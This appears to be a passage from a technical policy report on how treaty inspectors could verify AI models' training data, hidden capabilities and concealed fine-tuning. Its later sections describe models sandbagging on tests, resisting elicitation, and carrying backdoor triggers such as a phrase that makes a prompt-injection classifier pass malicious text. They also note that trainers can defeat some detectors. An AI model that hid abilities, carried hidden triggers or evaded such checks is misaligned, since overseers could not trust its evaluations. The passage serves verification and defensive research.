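Inspectors may also fail to recover a text because they did not try hard enough. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts did not help with every book, though, and inspectors can only use them if they have the text, so a state that suspected a rival of training on its secrets would have to give those secrets to the inspectors.

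The developer's choices also affect how much training text inspectors can recover. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation, and a developer can train a finished model not to recite. OpenAI told the Munich court that it takes many such measures. Inspectors with the weights can at least avoid any filter on the model's output, because they calculate the probabilities themselves. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining would give them better results, because the method works better on models that simply continue a text than on models trained to chat.

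### Membership inference and its missing error rate

A model may be unusually good at predicting a text that it can't recite. Membership inference tries to use this to tell whether the model trained on the text. In its simplest form, the tester measures the model's loss on the text and concludes that the model trained on it if the loss is below some threshold. More refined versions adjust for how easy the text is to predict.

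It is hard to know how low a loss must be to be suspicious. The false positive rate is the probability that a model trained without the text would still have a loss on it below the threshold. To measure this, someone would have to retrain the model many times on the same data minus that text. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for a large commercial model, because outsiders don't know the rest of the data and couldn't afford the training.

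A treaty like MIRI's would solve the access problem for declared runs, but measuring the false positive rate would still take a lot of compute. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 innocent models, or 600 million chip-hours if each took the two million that Upstage reported for Solar Open 2. For a small fine-tune of a known model, the same experiment could take fairly little compute.

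Researchers have looked for less demanding controls. The obvious one is to measure the loss on texts that the model can't have seen, such as articles written after its training ended, but this can give the wrong false positive rate even in very simple cases. For example, a text might be so easy to predict that half of all models trained without it would have a loss on it below the threshold, which makes its true false positive rate 50%. If the control texts are all so much harder to predict that none falls below the threshold, the tester will report a rate of zero.

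Later articles also differ from earlier ones in ways unrelated to whether the model was trained on them. They mention events that are absent from the training data, so the model's loss on them is higher, and an older article looks like training data by comparison even if the model was never trained on it. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this difference, but then the test covers only a few weeks of text. Developers' stated cutoff dates are also not always accurate.

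Zhang and colleagues argue that unpublished drafts are flawed controls, because publishing a text changes what other people write, and models learn from that writing too. The proposed test applies when a newspaper published one version of an article and kept the others private. If a model finds the published version much easier to predict, it was presumably trained on it. But suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model whose developer removed every line of the Harry Potter books from its data would still predict the real text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because the internet is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about Harry Potter.

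Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found a related weakness in the tests they examined, which often misclassified texts or images that were merely similar to something in the training data. They pointed out that a party accused on this evidence could discredit it in court by running the same test on similar items and showing how often it was wrong, as a government's lawyers surely would.

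Membership inference could still help an inspector choose where to look. If she had a million suspect documents, she could rank them by loss and try to recover word for word only the thousand with the lowest loss. She wouldn't need to know the method's error rate, because the recovered text would be the evidence.

### Planted strings

The owner of a text can get a real error rate by adding a string picked at random from a large set, such as a nine-digit number, before anyone can collect the text. If she later suspects that a model was trained on the text, she compares the model's loss on her string with its loss on the other strings she could have picked.

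A model that never saw the text has no reason to favour her number over the others. The counting argument behind the Stanford independence test therefore works here too. If she makes an accusation whenever her string ranks among the best k out of n possible strings, then

false positive rate ≤ k / n

For instance, if the model had not trained on her number, the chance that it would have the lowest loss out of 10,000 would be 1 in 10,000. The calculation requires no assumptions about how the developer trained the model and no second model for comparison.

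The test works only if the owner chose the string at random and the string did not influence anything else the model might learn from. A meaningless number hidden in a web page's code should meet the second condition, because nobody will quote it or write about it. To prove that she met the first, the owner could deposit a hash commitment to the string before releasing the text. Otherwise an accuser could search the model for a number to which it happens to assign a high probability and claim afterwards to have planted it.

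Planted strings can also show which copy of a dataset a model's training data came from, which recall alone can't do. A laboratory that shares a dangerous dataset with five partners could put a different number in each copy. If one of the numbers turned up in a rival's model, the laboratory would know which copy had leaked.

A negative result is again weak evidence, because a model may retain nothing of a number that occurred once among trillions of tokens, and a careful developer can strip out anything that looks like a random string. Zhang and colleagues also discuss watermarks, which are harder to remove. The owner of the text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same bias, and a statistical test can detect it even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark.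 Watermarking might therefore protect a large archive, but it would be little use for a single document. Neither method can help with text published before its owner added the number or watermark.

### WARP: estimating a mixture from two sets of weights

None of these tests measures the overall makeup of the training data. In *WARP*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Huang, Goyal and colleagues try to estimate that makeup for fine-tuned models. They assume that an inspector has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, knows which categories of text the developer might have used, and can get samples of each.

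The method starts from the change in the weights. Training on a text pushes the weights in a particular direction, so if the overall change is in the direction that sports articles would produce, the developer probably used a lot of sports articles.

A toy model with two weights shows the calculation. Suppose fine-tuning moved the weights from (0, 0) to (3, 4), a distance of 5. A sports article would push them in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a business article in the direction (0.8, −0.6). The score for each is its push multiplied entry by entry with the overall change, added up and divided by the distance:

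sports: (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) / 5 = 1
business: (0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4) / 5 = 0

The sports article points exactly along the path that training took, and the business article points at right angles to it.

In a real model, the direction in which a text pushes the weights changes during training, so investigators would ideally repeat the calculation at several checkpoints, but outsiders rarely have them. Huang and colleagues create 15 substitutes by blending the old and new weights in different proportions, from mostly old to mostly new. At each one, they score a sample of texts and average the scores by category. They then use either a fixed formula or a small neural network to turn the resulting table into estimates of each category's share of the training data. To train the network, they fine-tune their own copies of the base model on known mixtures.

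The experiments used BERT and GPT-2 Small, two old language models with a little over 100 million weights each. The training texts came from four collections, each with three to ten categories, such as news topics or star ratings in reviews. For each collection, both models were fine-tuned on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 texts. The table gives the average error in a category's estimated share, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

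| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference, added up by category | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with the trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The BERT result is good, but GPT-2 is much closer in design to today's chatbots, and its result is only a modest improvement on guessing without the model. Results also vary a lot around the averages. On the collection with ten categories, WARP's best error for GPT-2 was 0.063, which is better than guessing equal shares (0.069) but worse than membership inference (0.059). A real developer's data would have far more than ten categories.

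Surprisingly, the made-up checkpoints worked better than real ones. On BERT, the error was 0.046 with made-up checkpoints and 0.074 with checkpoints saved during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training takes a noisy path and that a smooth blend is easier to read. The method also still worked fairly well when they trained GPT-2 for longer than it needed.

The method's assumptions are a bigger problem for a treaty. The estimated shares always add up to 100% of the categories on the inspector's list, so forbidden data in a category she hadn't thought of would be counted under the listed ones. The final step also gives every category a share above zero, so the method can never show that a category was absent. With errors of five to ten percentage points, it could not detect a fine-tune in which 2% of the data was forbidden, even though that might be enough to teach a dangerous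 skill.

The method also needs the base model. Inspectors would have it if the party had deposited a reference checkpoint before fine-tuning. For pretraining, the equivalent would be the random starting weights, and nobody has shown that the method works across a full pretraining run.

### Clues in the token embeddings

The embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each token, holds a simple record of word use that can be read without a base model. In many models, a token's row in the input table gets a training signal only when that token appears in the text. Rows for tokens that never appear stay near their small starting values or shrink towards zero.

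*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used the size of each token's row in the embedding table to find tokens that models had hardly ever seen. A check on OLMo, whose training data is public, showed that row size tracked how often a token appeared in that data, from almost absent tokens to the most common ones. For models that use a single table for both input and output, Land and Bartolo instead measured how closely each row resembled the rows of tokens known to be unused.

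Under-trained tokens can reveal differences between training data sets. Several models use the vocabulary that OpenAI built for GPT-2, which includes tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. Land and Bartolo found that this token was under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models from other developers, but it was not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2. GPT-J and Phi-2 also had more under-trained tokens than GPT-2, probably because their training data was less like the text OpenAI had used to build the vocabulary.

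Anyone can try this on models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. Treaty inspectors who had the declared data could go further by counting how often each token occurs in it and looking for rows that are much better trained than the count would explain. A cluster of such tokens from one language or one kind of computer code would suggest that the developer had not declared everything. The clue would be coarse, because the tokenizer splits most technical terms into common pieces instead of giving them their own tokens. A developer who started from another model's embeddings would also inherit traces of that model's data.

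### AI systems that read weights

In 2026, researchers began giving weights directly to AI systems and asking what the network had learned. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes an experiment by Takehi and colleagues at MIT with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Takehi's team trained three small language models, one on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese in Latin letters, and removed the layers that connect each model to its vocabulary. Astra named the right language from the roughly 7 million remaining weights in all six attempts, two per model.

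Kundu repeated the test in November with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and three similar models. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was right for only one of the three languages. A fixed habit of answering "English" seems to explain Claude's results, but it can't explain Astra's, because Astra gave three different correct answers. The two experiments used different networks, so they don't fairly compare the AI systems.

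The pattern reversed on a question about behaviour. Both studies used pairs of fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. One copy in each pair was honest and the other was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Working from the weights alone, Astra failed to pick out the sycophantic copy in four attempts. Claude picked it out in all six of its attempts. This is limited evidence, because the six attempts covered only three pairs, and someone guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Claude also knew that one copy in each pair was sycophantic, an advantage that an inspector with a single sealed file wouldn't have.

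Kundu's other tests suggest that Claude relied partly on what is common. It recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, and in every run on the language models it included the component that copies earlier text. When he asked what data a network had trained on, it tended to name common datasets. In 11 of 21 runs on networks that generate simple shapes, it guessed handwritten digits, a dataset often used in machine-learning courses.

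Ahmed (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image-recognition networks with about 125,000 weights each. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs, for the networks trained on it, but it also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Ahmed then scrambled the numbers within each part of a CIFAR-10 network, which destroyed everything the network had learned. Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

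So a correct answer from such a system may reflect which datasets are popular more than what is in the weights. Inspectors could check for this as Ahmed did, by submitting scrambled files and networks with unusual training data alongside the real network. If the system gives the same answer for all of them, its answer is not evidence of what the real network was trained on.

A system trained to read weights might do better. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny networks and used it to look for hidden triggers. It caught 94% of the altered networks of one type but also flagged 20% of the clean ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.7. If an inspector thought there was a 10% chance that a network had been altered in this way, a flag would raise that to about 34%. The networks had around 2,000 weights, and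 Solar Open 2 has more than 100 million times as many.

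## Prohibited capabilities: testing a model that may underperform

Inspectors can test a model's abilities directly by running it. If a treaty banned models that can design a dangerous virus or break into a computer network unaided, inspectors could set such tasks, or safer stand-ins for them, and score the results. But the model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability when tested. Its owner may have trained it to do this, or the behaviour may have emerged unintentionally during training. Inspectors would respond with elicitation, which means prompting the model or training it further to bring out its full ability.

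If an inspector tests a model through its owner's interface, the owner can read her questions, filter the answers or pass the questions to a weaker model. She can prevent this by running the weights on her own computers. She can then also fine-tune the model as she likes and read its internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes as the model produces an answer.

### The UK sandbagging exercise

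*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these advantages help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the exercise with the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models and chose the tests. Two models had a hidden ability and three were benign. The red team could unlock the hidden abilities, so it knew how much each model underperformed. The rules required a gap of at least 10 percentage points between locked and unlocked scores on at least one test.

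A blue team of the same size had to identify the models with hidden abilities. It had the raw weights, the models' test scores and a weaker model that it knew to be benign, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could not train the models in the first phase, which gave it 160 person-hours, but could in the second, which added 80. The table shows its estimate, at the end of each phase, of the probability that each model had a hidden ability.

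| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid abilities on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability at hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It accused all three benign models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. Training let it correct its verdicts on Cedar and Maple, but it also reversed its correct verdict on Oak, so it ended with two right out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two and a half right on average.

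The team probably overstated its confidence, because the rules counted a model as caught only if the team was at least 90% confident. Even so, in the first phase it flagged one of the two guilty models and all three innocent ones, so a flag was, if anything, evidence of innocence. Five models are far too few to estimate an error rate. In an earlier practice game with five simpler models, the team flagged one of the two that were hiding something and none of the other three, so the errors seem to depend heavily on how hard the other side tries.

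### Why the blue team accused benign models

Most of the first-phase mistakes came from reading the models' answers and trying different instructions. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's science answers thought its score of 49.9% was suspiciously close to half. The blue team also tried 16 instructions, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a benign one, but some benign models improved more than Cedar.

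Yew was a copy of the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look bigger than it was. The blue team expected more of a model that size and read its ordinary mistakes as signs of deceit. The rules barred the team from working out which public models the five came from, but treaty inspectors could avoid the team's error by running the tests of common origin described earlier. These would match Yew to Llama-3.1-8B and Cedar to the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B, which would make Cedar's poor scores look odd. This would not work on a model that a state had trained from scratch.

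Reading internal activity gave better results. The blue team used probes, small classifiers trained to distinguish a model's internal activity when it plays an honest character from its activity when it plays a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar raised scores on many tests, more consistently than they did for any other model. But they also reacted to Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to change its verdict on Cedar.

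Training worked best. The blue team trained a model repeatedly on the correct answer to one test question, then measured its score on that test. Cedar improved sharply. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles, but the researchers did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. On the tests where the researchers tried it, training on one example brought out all of both models' hidden ability.

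But innocent models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. That would suit a treaty that bans an ability, since inspectors would not need to prove that anyone had hidden it. But the result comes from two sandbagging models, both made from the same original model. Abilities may also be easier to recover from models that researchers built to underperform than from a model that underperforms because of goals it acquired in training.

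### Newer ways to detect sandbagging

A multiple-choice test can in principle expose sandbagging without access to the weights. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that is guessing should get about 25 right and will get 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests. A score of 12 therefore suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this method to catch people who feign memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that it did not work on small language models told to underperform, because they favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, and a model that always picks option A scores about 25%, the same as one that is guessing.

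*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that does require the weights. Each attention layer contains many units called heads, which work in parallel. The researchers asked four open models the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with instructions that rewarded wrong answers, and recorded which heads' outputs rose and fell together. When the models underperformed, heads tended to lose these links with their usual group. Switching off the heads that lost the most links recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly.

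To choose those heads, the researchers needed runs in which they knew the model was trying. An inspector would need such runs for the forbidden task, but may not have any.

Probes can also mistake fine-tuning for sandbagging, which is a more serious problem than double negatives because almost every model that a developer releases has had some fine-tuning. In tests on small models, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, found that probes flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models.

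### Was the ability already there?

If a model fails a test for a prohibited capability but passes after inspectors train it, its owner will say that the inspectors taught it the skill, and this may be partly true. The red team measured only 13 points of hidden ability in Oak on the hacking puzzles, yet training raised its score by about 35. An inspector who attributed the whole increase to hidden ability would have overstated that ability almost threefold.

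One way to separate the two is to measure how much information the training had to supply. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score before training. The latent one should take much less information to bring out. They measure this as

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it learns from that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum runs over all the training examples. If the loss is in bits, a model that is guessing among four options has a loss of 2 bits per question.

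Two models could both start training with a loss of 2 bits per example and finish at 0.1. If the first drops to 0.1 after three examples, its total loss above the final level is 3 × 1.9 = 5.7 bits. If the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its loss exceeds the final level by 0.95 bits on average, for a total of 950 bits. The first model probably had the ability before training, even though both models have the same scores before and after.

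A low total is not proof, though, because a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about a simple rule, as Donoway and colleagues show. The tic-tac-toe result is a similar case in practice. A low total is stronger evidence when the skill is too complicated to fit into the training examples. Their paper develops the theory on toy models, so its accuracy in a real dispute is unknown.

Inspectors could also limit how many weights the training may change. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At two bytes each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text, which is far too little to teach a model virology. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. Ten thousand weights can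 hold 20,000 bytes, enough for several pages of instructions, so passing a test after changing that many would be less convincing evidence that the model already had the capability.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with skilled staff and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, another in biology with access to a web browser, and a third in hacking on 264 practice challenges.

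The released model scored zero on a test of written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the biology training, it exceeded the human expert score of about 20%. Part of this rise came from knowledge the model already had but had refused to give. Even the trained version scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where refusals were not a problem.

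The hacking version improved only slightly on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to ending refusals and to the browser, but the original model had never refused the hacking tasks.

Inspectors could use the same breakdown. A rise from ending refusals shows an ability that was already in the weights, and a rise from adding the browser shows what the model can do with a tool. Only the rest of the rise is open to the objection that inspectors taught the model something new. Testing after each step would show how large that remainder is.

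OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that even the retrained models stayed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. An important gap for a treaty is that OpenAI did not give the rival models the same training, so the study doesn't show how far the same budget would have taken them.

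### Deep Ignorance: hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison that the gpt-oss study lacks. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data and others after a filter had removed documents that might concern dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining collection. They also took the model trained on all the data and suppressed its biology knowledge afterwards. They could therefore compare models that had never learned the material with models that had learned it but no longer showed it.

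Next the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the same subjects, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. The suppressed models recovered the knowledge quickly, even when they were trained instead on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not restore it in the filtered models.

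The Wikipedia result is especially useful for attribution because a model that regains a skill after training on text that does not teach it must have had the skill before. The filtered model confirms that the text does not teach the skill. But failing to regain a skill this way does not clear a model, because Oak did not improve at hacking puzzles when the blue team trained it on other subjects.

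These were small models, and the researchers tested their knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which can mislead. On the original version of the main biology test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also warn that a stronger attack might have recovered more.

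### A fixed budget and a control model

A treaty could apply these lessons by requiring the parties to agree, before anyone opens the file, on the test, the pass mark, the tools, the training examples and a budget for elicitation. Inspectors would then use the same procedure on both the suspect model and a control, a model of similar size and general ability that they know complies with the treaty.

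| Suspect model | Control model | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without training | Fails without training | The suspect has the ability |
| Passes after training | Fails after training | The suspect probably had much of the ability already |
| Passes after training | Passes after training | The training may have taught both models |
| Fails after training | Fails after training | No sign of the ability at this budget |

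The control also helps inspectors choose what to train the model on. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that training on the test task may teach the skill, while training on other tasks may miss a model that underperforms only on the test task. With a control, inspectors can train on the test task and see how much of the improvement comes from learning the skill during training.

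Elicitation need not take much compute. O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.055% as many tokens to attack their models as to train them. Upstage declared 2 million chip-hours for Solar Open 2, and the same share of that would be about 1,100 chip-hours.

A good control would be much more expensive, because training one from scratch on filtered data could cost as much as training the suspect model. If the owner is accused of adding the ability recently, inspectors could instead use an earlier reference checkpoint of the same model, which would closely match the suspect model in size, design and training. That would not work if the ability was already present but hidden when the owner deposited the checkpoint.

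A poorly matched control can mislead inspectors. In the UK exercise, the trusted reference model responded to different prompts than the other benign models did, so comparing them with it misled the blue team. Several controls would be better than one. With 19 controls, a compliant suspect that was no more likely than any of them to improve the most would do so by chance only one time in 20. Real models differ in ways that affect how fast they learn, so this figure is less reliable than the exact p-values from shuffling a model's hidden units.

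Inspectors should also test a model that they know has a hidden ability. If their procedure failed to expose that ability, the suspect model's failure under the same procedure would be very little evidence that it lacks the prohibited capability.

Treaty drafters could avoid the attribution problem by banning any model that passes the test within the agreed budget, whether or not it had the skill beforehand. OpenAI took this approach to gpt-oss because it wanted to know what an attacker could make of the model. Such a rule would suit a government that is mainly worried about what a rival could do next month. But a party could break the rule without doing anything underhand, and a model that complied one year might violate it the next because training methods had improved. Redwood Research recommends repeating such tests as methods advance.

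### Why a low score is weak evidence

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a forbidden ability. After elicitation, 80% of models with the ability pass a test for it, as do 1% of models without it. A pass raises the probability to nearly 99%, but a failure lowers it only to about 17%. The 80% is also a guess, because nobody can count the abilities that stayed hidden. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) notes that people have often drawn new abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

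The best elicitation method also varies by case. Hofstätter and colleagues found that on open-ended programming tasks, only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered the abilities of their most resistant models. In the UK exercise, however, training against refusals recovered nothing. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, although training on example solutions quickly restored their abilities.

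Example solutions may be impossible to write for open-ended research, and for forbidden skills, inspectors would have to hold dangerous material. If the model is better at the task than whoever wrote the examples, it may never show its best work by copying them. Redwood Research mentions a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so a human example would have been a poor guide to how the agents worked best.

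### Tools, software and running time

What a model can do depends partly on things outside its weights. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could not answer many of the biology questions from memory, but they did well when given a passage containing the answer. With a search engine, such a model might pass a test that it would fail in a sealed room.

Extra attempts help as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

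1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. Whether the model "can" do the task depends on which of these situations the treaty is meant to cover.

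A model's capabilities also depend on the software around it. Many of gpt-oss's failures at hacking were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. OpenAI gave it only basic software for using a browser and a terminal. Wallace and colleagues cite work in which more elaborate software that tracked progress and split up the task improved results. An owner could therefore make a model more capable without changing its weights, and their hash would still match the one on deposit. To test the system the owner uses, inspectors would need that software as well, and a treaty could require the owner to deposit it with the weights.

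## Concealed fine-tuning: hidden triggers and hidden objectives

A secret fine-tune can be far too small for a compute limit to catch. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to recognise prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI system will read. Adding 25 doctored examples to the 546 ordinary ones also taught the model to classify malicious text as harmless if it began with a particular phrase. In tests the phrase worked every time, and the model still classified about 95% of ordinary prompts correctly. By the 6ND rule, the training took less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is a millionth of the further training that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

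A treaty could instead require parties to declare all fine-tuning, however minor. Inspectors would then often find changes the party had already explained, and would have to determine whether the explanation was complete.

### Subtracting the reference checkpoint

Inspectors are in a much better position if they hold a reference checkpoint from before the fine-tuning. After confirming with a test of common origin that the suspect file descends from it, they can subtract one set of weights from the other:

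ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights shows which parts of the model changed and by how much. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found in experiments that an ordinary fine-tune moved the weights by only about a thousandth of their overall size.

The difference can also show how the party trained the model. Lelle used LoRA, a popular low-cost method that builds the change to each matrix by multiplying two much thinner matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical LoRA fine-tune sets about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The multiplication leaves an algebraic pattern in ΔW that full fine-tuning normally doesn't, so inspectors could check a party's claim about which method it used.

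None of this shows what the change does, because a difference of the same size in the same layers could make a model more polite or add a hidden behavior triggered by a secret password.

### Naming a trigger without running the model

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, like the phrase in Lelle's experiment. Khilar found a way to identify part of the trigger from the weights, without running the suspect model.

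The test models answered questions about capital cities in which the user suggested an answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, both an ordinary model and a backdoored one answer Lima. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agrees that the answer is Quito. The training data also paired decoy openings, such as "Quartz tally:", with the correct answer, so a method couldn't succeed just by flagging unusual openings.

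Finding a trigger by trying every possible sequence would take too long. One of the models, SmolLM2-360M, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, so an inspector testing a million a second would need nearly 200,000 years. She might succeed sooner, because models often respond to more than the exact trigger. Lelle's model learned one citation of an internet standard as its trigger and then responded to 96% of prompts that cited any standard in the same series.

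Khilar's method avoids the search by giving every token a score:

1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune (one known to have no backdoor) from the suspect weights. Use only the early layers, and only the matrices that a token's vector enters first.
2. Run the original model, which the inspector trusts, on every token in the vocabulary, and record the token's vector as it reaches each of those layers.
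3. Multiply each token's vector by the weight difference. The length of the result measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.
4. Compare each token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tunes.

A toy example shows the third step. Suppose the weight difference is a matrix with rows (0.01, 0.30) and (0.02, 0.40), and two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the matrix by each vector gives (0.01, 0.02) for the first token, which has a length of 0.02, and (0.30, 0.40) for the second, which has a length of 0.50. Fine-tuning changed the response to the second token more than 20 times as much as the response to the first.

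The fourth step is necessary because fine-tunes of the same model resemble each other. When Khilar scored the whole vocabulary in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what the raw score measures therefore comes from the original model. To remove it, Khilar calculates

z = (s − m) / d

where s is the token's score in the suspect model, and m and d are the average and standard deviation of its scores across pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose "because" scores 0.90 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Its z is 0.5, which is unremarkable. If "ledger" scores only 0.50 but has a clean average of 0.10 and the same standard deviation, its z is 10. On three triggers that Khilar scored both ways, the raw score never put a trigger token first and the standardised score always did.

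Five clean fine-tunes, plus one more for the subtraction, are enough, and they don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model. An inspector with a reference checkpoint could make them herself.

### How far to trust a recovered trigger

Khilar fixed the scoring method before making the triggers for the main test. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2 Medium. A random guess would be right about once in ten thousand tries, so luck can't explain the result. But the 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, and six successes out of six show, at 95% confidence, only that the method works on at least 61% of triggers like these.

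A named trigger is especially useful to an inspector because she can check it. On an isolated computer, she can add the word to the start of a range of prompts and see whether the suspect model starts to behave differently from the reference checkpoint. If it does, she can show both governments the behaviour itself.

She can't skip this check, because the method detects a by-product of the backdoor rather than the mechanism that makes it work. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still identified its trigger.

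Khilar also used the scores as a yes-or-no test for backdoors. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate than the clean models used for comparison. Adjusting for the overall size of the change removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model. However, with only six clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as 39%, so governments would need to test far more clean models before relying on the adjusted version.

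A trainer who knows how the test works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The test is therefore best suited to parties who didn't expect it, and a negative result would be weak evidence of innocence.

### From 1.5 billion weights to 7 billion

The models in Khilar's main test had fewer than 400 million weights, and methods that examine weights may not work as well on larger models. Lelle tested a simpler method, which measures how unevenly a fine-tune's changes are spread across the model's matrices. On the model with 1.5 billion weights, the method had an AUC (area under the curve) of 1.00, meaning every backdoored fine-tune scored higher than every clean one. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, the AUC fell to 0.65, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

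The second figure comes from 19 backdoored fine-tunes and four clean ones, which make 76 pairs. An AUC of 0.65 means the backdoored model scored higher in about 49 of them. The estimate is rough because there were only four clean models. But Lelle found that in the larger model, the random numbers at the start of fine-tuning affected the measurement more than the backdoor did, which plausibly explains the drop.

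The method also transferred poorly between model families. On a small Llama model, the measurement that had previously worked perfectly scored only 0.56, while several others scored 1.00. That comparison used only six fine-tunes, so one of many possible measurements could easily separate them perfectly by chance.

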